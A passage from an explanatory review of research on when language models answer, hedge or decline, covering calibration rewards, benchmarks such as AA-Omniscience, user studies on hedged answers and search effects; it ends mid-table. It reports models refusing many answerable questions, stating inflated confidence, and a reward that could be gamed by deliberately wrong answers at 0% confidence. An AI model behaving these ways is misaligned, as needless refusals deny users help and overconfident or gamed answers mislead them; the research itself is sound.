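When the team multiplied the same outputs by 100, the effect nearly disappeared in eight of the ten models. Only the two Gemma models still answered far fewer unanswerable questions than without the intervention. The network rescales its running total before each new layer, so one very large contribution makes the others negligible. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention components are too weak to guarantee a refusal alone. Another possibility is that we can learn little about how a network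 normally works from one in such an abnormal state.

Removing the "commitment" components switched 31.7% of all decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the opposite of what their label suggests. Removing the "abstention" components switched more decisions to answering than to declining on average, as expected, but had the opposite effect in four of the ten models.

The labels are misleading because the gates respond to the difference between a component's effects on unanswerable and answerable questions. A component is labelled "abstention" if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even if it pushes the model towards answering both. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component with this label adds 1.5 to the margin on unanswerable questions and 0.3 on answerable ones, so it pushes harder towards answering where the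 model should decline. The "commitment" components are the ones that help to separate the two kinds of question. When the team removed them, the chance that a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one fell by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points when the team removed the same number of components at random.

The circuit contains information that the models do not use in their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. It gained an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it was not trained on. A similar classifier that used random components outside the circuit did no better than the margin.

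However, unsolved research problems do not read like ordinary questions, so the classifier could have relied partly on wording. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a misremembered birthday. A model could become much better at spotting unanswerable questions and still be poor at judging which other questions it can answer.

### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

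Users of commercial assistants usually cannot see hidden states or token scores. They can ask the model for a probability, known as verbalised confidence, or go by phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The model generates both as text, and they need not match what a probe would find.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost when a model states its confidence in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that asking a model for a probability is less accurate than reading its token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found the opposite for models trained on human feedback. Stated confidence is often too high. In an experiment described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, four language models and a group of people all tended to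 overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results.

Another approach ignores the model's statements about itself and asks the same question several times. Suppose a model gives the population of Boston, Lincolnshire, ten times. Seven answers mean 35,124, two mean 66,900 and one means 41,000. The simplest score is the share that agree with the most common answer, here 0.7. Semantic entropy, one of the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested, takes the whole spread into account:

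entropy = −Σ s ln s

The sum runs over the different meanings, and s is the share of answers with each meaning. Here it is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Sorting by meaning keeps "35,124" and "about 35,100 people" from counting as a disagreement. A second language model usually does the sorting by judging whether two answers imply each other.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. It also failed to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, where an answerable question had lower entropy than an unanswerable one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that entropy is low both when a model keeps giving the same answer and when it keeps declining to answer.

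### The Brier score

Researchers often grade stated probabilities with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single answer it is

(q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The score for a set of answers is the average.

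Exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If 60% of a model's answers are right and it gives each one 90% confidence, its score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it gives each one 60% confidence, its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. It is then perfectly calibrated, but like the model in Yona and colleagues' example, it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It could get below 0.24 with the same answers only by giving higher confidence to the right ones than to the wrong ones. The Brier score therefore measures both calibration and discrimination, whereas a measure of calibration alone would give this model a perfect score.

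### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues made the Brier score part of a training reward. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and then states a confidence. It earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96. A wrong answer loses 0.64 with 80% confidence but only 0.01 with 10%. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

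p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty, another common way to grade forecasts, would not work either. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, would average −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

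This reward does not teach the model to abstain, since even a poor guess earns slightly more than nothing. Instead, the developer can choose a penalty L for wrong answers after training and withhold every answer whose stated confidence is below L/(1 + L), as with a filter.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and the rest included neither. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten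 bands by confidence.

| | Right (%) | Discrimination (%) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Original model | 39.7 | 54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 66 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Six unfamiliar datasets** | | | | |
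| Original model | 53.3 | 54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 53.9 | 58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 56.2 | 68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone left the model's stated confidence useless for finding errors. Adding the Brier score to training fixed much of this and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the model no longer overstating its confidence. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.24, not far from the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's discrimination of 69% is better than chance but modest. It is slightly below that of the model in Yona and colleagues' simulation, which had to withhold about half of its right answers.

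On the unfamiliar datasets, discrimination held up well, but calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A developer who withheld answers below 75% confidence could not assume that the rest were right at least 75% of the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new datasets is often still high. They also found that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

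The separate confidence model in the table is a second network of the same size, trained to judge the first one's answers. It did almost as well as the calibration reward on HotpotQA but worse on the unfamiliar datasets. In a similar experiment with maths problems, it had better discrimination than the calibration reward on familiar material (78% compared with 67%) but worse on new datasets (55% compared with 60%). The reward may therefore be most useful when developers cannot predict what users will ask, though discrimination of 60% is still weak.

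The reward improved calibration more than reasoning about uncertainty did. When the model rewarded only for correctness was told to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained for calibration was told to skip this analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but it wrote less than half as much text. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score.

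### Confidence after a search

When a model answers from memory, its confidence only has to track p. When it searches, its confidence also has to reflect q and any mistakes in earlier steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a model cannot estimate how unreliable its tools are by examining itself, and that researchers developed most confidence measures for single questions without tools.

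An agent can be well calibrated at each step of a task but poorly calibrated on the task as a whole. Suppose an agent takes three steps and gets each one right 80% of the time. It gets all three right 51% of the time if errors at different steps are unrelated, but 80% of the time if the same tasks cause errors at every step. Its confidence in each step would be the same in both cases. Errors in real agents are related, because each step builds on the text of the earlier ones.

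Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step. Some agents were overconfident only in the later stages, when they may have built a long chain of reasoning on an early mistake. Averaging over all points in a task hid this problem.

Measures based on agreement between a model's answers do not reveal disagreement between its sources. Ten answers that all draw on the same retrieved page will agree with one another even if the page is wrong. Hintsanen's gate did worst on contradictory sources for this reason. A system would have to compare the sources themselves to detect the conflict.

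### What readers do with doubt

Readers respond strongly to how a model words its confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Small differences in wording mattered: people relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's", compared with the 52% for "pretty sure".

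Without such cues, readers are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. The first 122 saw the explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o wrote by default. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75–78% of the time, but the readers' estimates did so only 59–60% of the time.

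The other 179 people saw long and short explanations, which the team had prompted the models to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them spot errors. To simulate a model with honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

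But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to improve on the model, so recognising that its answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

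Kim and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them look things up. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like").

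| Participants' correct answers (%) | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI without doubt | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| AI with impersonal doubt on half its answers | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| AI with first-person doubt on half its answers | 90.2 | 47.8 |

In the planned analysis, first-person doubt lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The smaller effects of impersonal doubt could have been due to chance. The team also ran an unplanned analysis, in which first-person doubt raised people's accuracy by about 15 points on the questions the AI got wrong, without lowering it on the others. People who never saw the AI's answer still did much better on the questions it got wrong.

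Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so it was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. It could not show people which answers were wrong, and must have helped by making them more careful. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing an internet search after a doubtful answer, compared with 23% after a confident one. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future. Doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more.

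These figures allow a rough comparison between hedging an answer and withholding it, which Yona and colleagues' proposal depends on. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw answers without doubt gained 10.6 points when the AI was right and lost 31.7 when it was wrong, so seeing such an answer was worthwhile only if it had at least a 75% chance of being right. With first-person doubt, the gain was 11.3 points and the loss 12.7, which lowers the threshold to about 53%. By this estimate, a hedge makes it reasonable to show many answers that would do harm if stated flatly, but readers are still better off without an answer that is probably wrong. The estimate applies only to yes-or-no questions that people could research for themselves.

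A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave medical questions of the same kind to 192 people in four groups of 48. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words. The scores came from GPT-4o mini itself.

| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Score for each step | Highlighted words |
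|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (%) | 51.7 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Agreed with the AI overall (%) | 67.4 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 73.0 |
| Answered correctly (%) | 65.7 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |

None of the displays made people reliably more accurate, and highlighting words made them agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step led people to click on a source less often, for 32% of questions compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that seeing clearly where the uncertainty lay may have made outside checks seem unnecessary.

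The two medical experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Kim and colleagues used plain sentences, while the later team used bars, diagrams and coloured text. The later team also didn't adjust the model's confidence scores. Unadjusted scores are often high even when the answer is wrong, so many errors may have carried little warning. With 48 people in each group, the later experiment could also have missed an effect as small as the 6-point drop in agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

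## Refusals and errors when models answer from memory

Outsiders can rarely look inside a commercial model, but they can ask it thousands of factual questions without a search tool and count the right answers, the wrong answers and the refusals. Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, and OpenAI's 2025 summary of their research gives the full counts:

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
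|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The GPT-5 model answered 48% of the questions and got 22% of all questions right. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered the same share, it would have got about 12% right. The GPT-5 model's refusals were therefore probably not random, unless it knew much more than o4-mini. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

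### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a larger benchmark of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Software built on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

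A second language model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or an abstention. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. An admission of ignorance followed by two possible answers also counts as an abstention, even if one of them is correct.

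The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partly right answers. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It follows that

index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

with accuracy in per cent and the hallucination rate as a fraction.

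Suppose a model has 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, it answers 60 correctly, answers half of the other 40 incorrectly and declines the rest, so its index is 60 − 20 = 40. A model with 50% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate gets 50 right and 5 wrong, for an index of 45. The less accurate model scores higher because it gives 10 fewer right answers but 15 fewer wrong ones. Its results are better overall if a wrong answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

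The hallucination rate differs from risk, which is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had 81%. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gave 39 right and about 49 wrong. Leaving out partly right answers, the risk was 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5. Haiku's answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's, and its hallucination rate was lower because it answered far fewer questions.

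A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. None of those models declined more than 58% of the questions. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The other 99% of its responses that were not right must have been abstentions or partly right answers. A model of this size can hold few of the facts in such a difficult test, so it probably declined nearly every question.

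### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a revised version of the test, with 3,000 questions. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the leaderboard on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Those marked "about" are calculated from the index's formula.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers (% of all questions) | Index |
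|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 68 | about 69 | about 22 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65 | 50 | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | about 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4 | about 2 | 46 |

Among these four models, the more questions a model answered correctly, the more often it gave wrong answers to the rest. OpenAI's models also guessed much more often than Google's. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% at maximum effort, and in November Artificial Analysis reported 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the same setting.

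A model can know more without guessing more. Carbon's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, and it still had the second-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard. Google had released both models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published these results. In the 2025 tests, larger open-weight models were more accurate than smaller ones, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower or higher.

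Carbon's low rate could mean that it is better at recognising what it knows, or only that Google has made it more cautious. Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and Fable about 90%. To match Carbon's results at Carbon's coverage, Fable would have to withhold 27 answers per hundred questions, and 17 of those would have to be wrong. If it withheld answers at random, only six or seven would be wrong. A good confidence estimator might pick out enough of the wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 60–85% of the answers that filters withheld were wrong, but those models were much smaller and made more errors to begin with. Artificial Analysis publishes results at only one level of caution for each model and effort setting, so its figures are not enough to show which explanation is right. To find out, it would have to collect a confidence score with every answer and compare the models'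 risk at several levels of coverage.

### How the penalty affects the ranking

The index assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, which is a penalty L of 1. Fable and Argon tie at 46 because Fable gives 20 more right answers per hundred questions and 20 more wrong ones. With other penalties, the order changes:

| Approximate score per 100 questions | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
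|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 57 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 57 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 56 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 47 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable would be the best choice for someone who wants ideas to check, and Argon for someone who cannot check the answers and would be badly harmed by an error. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, partly because a program that refuses every question ranks so high under the current penalty. With that change, the top three models in late 2026 would have had almost equal scores.

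These scores assume that each model would behave the same way whatever the penalty. A model told that errors are heavily penalized might decline to answer more often, and Fable's score at L = 9 would then be less bad. Kalai and colleagues' experiments with stated penalties suggest that current models adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a prominent ranking now gives developers some reason to train models to abstain.

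However, the combined formula implies a penalty that depends on the model's other results. An extra right answer raises accuracy but leaves fewer responses that were not right, so errors make up a larger share of them and the hallucination rate rises. At Opus 5.5's level of accuracy and guessing, answering one more question would raise its expected score only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right. The threshold is about 58% for Carbon, and under the plain index it is 50% for every model. The combined formula would also give a program that declined every question the full 5% for never hallucinating.

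### Changes since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with an index of 4.8. Later results on the original 6,000 questions were much higher:

| Model | First results | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 81 | about −10 |
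| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53 | 88 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum) | 2026 | about 59 | 92 | about 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | September 2026 | 63 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | September 2026 | 50 | 15 | 42 |

At first, the leading models improved mainly by knowing more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points because its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best, even though it guessed more than GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol was even more accurate and almost never declined to answer. Other models at the time were more cautious but less knowledgeable. On one 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

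The pattern changed in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 4 points more accurate. Wrong answers fell from about 38 to 19 per hundred questions, and most of the errors that disappeared became abstentions or partly right answers. Withholding GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at random until its errors halved would also have halved its right answers, to about 30 per hundred, whereas Astra gave 63. Halving errors without losing accuracy is better evidence that a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones than a low hallucination rate alone, though Astra may also have had a better store of facts.

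Google's gain is harder to interpret. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's accuracy is 5 points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although Argon did far better on most other tests. It seems unlikely that Argon had learned fewer facts, so it may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same index (42 and 43), but Argon gave 13 fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 11 fewer wrong ones.

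On the new question set, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while its accuracy slipped from 50% to 48%. Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The corrections may explain Argon's drop, because a model that gives the true answer is marked as hallucinating when the answer key is wrong. A few such questions would make little difference to Astra, which made 19 errors per hundred questions, but could account for many of Argon's seven or eight. The two versions may also have used different graders, since Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the new version uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Very low hallucination rates depend heavily on the quality of the questions, and Artificial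 Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Most of these models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and evidence from 2025 suggests that training them to do this makes them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, their benchmark, which includes questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Larger models were little better than smaller ones. A carefully written prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

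Given the late 2026 results, reasoning training probably need not have this effect. Argon reached its 4% hallucination rate at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra's rate was far below GPT-5.6 Sol's with both at maximum effort. But the two benchmarks test different skills. Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model only needs to recognise when it does not know it. Many questions in AbstentionBench are unanswerable, so the model has to notice what is wrong with the question. A model could admit that it does not know the date of a real court case and still invent a date for a case that never happened.

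### One prompt, one kind of question

Artificial Analysis tells every model that saying it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model will decline too often if the instruction makes it answer only when certain, and guess too often if the instruction has no effect. Part of the difference between Google's models and the others may therefore come from how they respond to this one sentence. Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's answers, as they did with DeepSeek's answers about Kalai's birthday. Users seldom give an assistant such an instruction, so the models may guess more in ordinary use than in this test.

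The hallucination rate also treats every wrong answer as one where the model should have abstained. Some wrong answers are guesses, but a model can have good reason to be confident in others, such as a false claim that appeared in many of its training documents. Vague answers can avoid being counted as hallucinations, because a partly right answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, lowers the rate just as an abstention does.

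All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also chose questions that were difficult for leading models at the time, so the error rates do not apply to everyday questions. The overall ranking does not hold for every subject either. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could work well with a search tool, because it can look up the answer when it recognizes that it does not know. But a model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model that does not know what MCP stands for might search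 for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

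## Refusals and errors when models can search

When a search fails to find the answer, a model may decline because the results make clear that it has no basis for one, or it may turn related details in the results into a wrong answer. Researchers have found both effects. Which is stronger seems to depend on the kind of question, the wording of the prompt and how often the model searches.

### Facts newer than the source

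Thakur and colleagues built *DeclineCraft* from the Minecraft wiki. Their searchable copy holds 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and contains answers to 700 of the benchmark's questions. Another 300 questions are about features that appear only on pages created later. Each question opens with a short scene based on the older pages, so a search tends to return text about similar, older features. For a question about copper horse armor, the search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

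The team tested 27 models. Thirteen could run with or without extended reasoning, which made 40 configurations. Each configuration answered the questions without the wiki, then with five passages from a single search, and then with up to two more rounds of searching if it judged the passages insufficient. In the prompt, the team allowed models to use their own knowledge as well as the passages, and instructed them to decline if neither contained the answer. Another language model sorted the replies, and its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96% of a sample.

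Given the five passages, Llama 3.3 70B abstained on the copper horse armor question instead of making up a value. Even with the passages, Qwen3 32B denied the question's premise, then gave the value for golden horse armor.

| Mean of 40 configurations (%) | No search | One search | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Abstained | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
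| Attempted an answer | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted an answer | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

With one search, models declined more of the questions they could not answer and fewer of those they could. The correct abstention rate rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. If models had simply become more cautious, they would have declined more of both kinds of question, so the search must have helped them tell which questions they could answer.

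Models can guess the answers to some of the "unanswerable" questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data end in June 2024, got 19.8% of these questions right without the wiki, probably by guessing from older rules of the game. For instance, it could assume that a new copper tool works like an iron one. But only about one in five of its attempts was right, so it should have declined most of these questions unless errors did very little harm.

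### Why further searches reduced abstention

Further rounds of searching lowered the correct abstention rate by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. The fall was significant in 30 configurations, and no configuration improved significantly.

One question is about the "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that was added to the game after the cut-off. It has twelve archetypes. Without the wiki, GPT-OSS 120B invented three. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After more searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, treated the two as the same, and listed three sizes.

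The amount of text may be part of the cause. In a comparison of 11 models, the mean correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated searches. The prompt used in the further search rounds may also have contributed, because it included questions about whether the models had enough information and what else to look up, but not about whether they should answer at all.

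Better-matched passages may also make it harder for models to decline. Across 12 models, the correct abstention rate was 59.4% with plain keyword search and 49.8% with the most elaborate method, which rewrote the query and reordered the results. Average accuracy was about 66% with keyword search and 71.4% with the elaborate method. Few of these differences were significant for individual models. When the team removed the opening scenes from the questions, which made the results less likely to include pages on familiar things, abstention rose in all ten models tested, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%.

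*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) directly tested the effect of near misses. One question asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the retrieved page mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader group. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose from five diseases and the option "not enough information". Qwen2.5 7B declined 83.8% of the questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its group, but only 55.3% when the page named the group. In the second case, 59% of its answers were right.

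The two sets of questions could have differed in other ways, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 pages that named the exact disease. Models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the team replaced the disease's name with that of its group than when it deleted the sentence naming the disease. The group's name was not enough to justify an answer, because most of the wrong options came from the same group.

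Models have even more trouble with false passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) found that three small models reliably declined to answer when the evidence was missing. When one retrieved passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the questions, despite instructions to abstain if unsure of the evidence. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error.

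### Model size, release date and reasoning

Larger models answered the Minecraft questions more accurately. But when models were allowed one search, Thakur and colleagues found no significant relation between the correct abstention rate and either model size or release date.

Newer models do significantly better only if premise denials count as abstentions. Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the Qwen3.5 models averaged 35.1% and denied the premise of most of the others. With denials included, the scores would be 72.0% for Command A and 73.9% for the Qwen3.5 models. Including denials measures how often a model avoids inventing an answer, while excluding them also penalizes a model for telling a player that a real item does not exist.

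Without the wiki, turning on extended reasoning lowered the correct abstention rate by an average of 14 points in the 13 models that allowed the comparison. More than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the average decline disappears if denials count as abstentions. With one search, reasoning made almost no difference on average, because the rate rose by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 points in the other seven.

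The prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the model's sources. Mentioning this might prevent many denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

### Models fine-tuned to decline

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B, based on Qwen2.5 3B, learned to answer only from retrieved documents. With one search, its correct abstention rate was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Accuracy on all answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

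If the original model had declined questions at random until it attempted as few answerable ones as Trust-Align 3B, it would have declined about 71% of the unanswerable ones. Trust-Align 3B declined a larger share, so it had learned something about which questions lacked an answer. But it was poor at choosing which answerable questions to attempt. The original model scored 43.2% on those that Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its 49.1% overall, which means many of the refusals replaced good answers.

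Abstain-R1, another 3-billion-parameter model, did better, with a correct abstention rate of 87.7% while attempting 73.1% of the answerable questions. Much of this came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original model had a correct abstention rate of 75.7% and attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions, so training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3. Gemma 4 31B, which had no such specialised training, had a correct abstention rate of 83.3% and attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions.

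A strict prompt can have much the same effect as Trust-Align's training. When Thakur and colleagues gave six ordinary models one passage per question and told them to use nothing else, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. Many refusals of answerable questions were correct under these instructions, because the passage supplied was the one the question was based on only 46% of the time.

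### Questions that no source can answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about search. The study used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions concern the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

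Nine models answered with and without a search tool that they could use up to ten times. By the paper's averages, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for much of the fall, since its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the averages are:

| Abstention, mean of the other eight models (%) | Without search | With search |
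|---|---|---|
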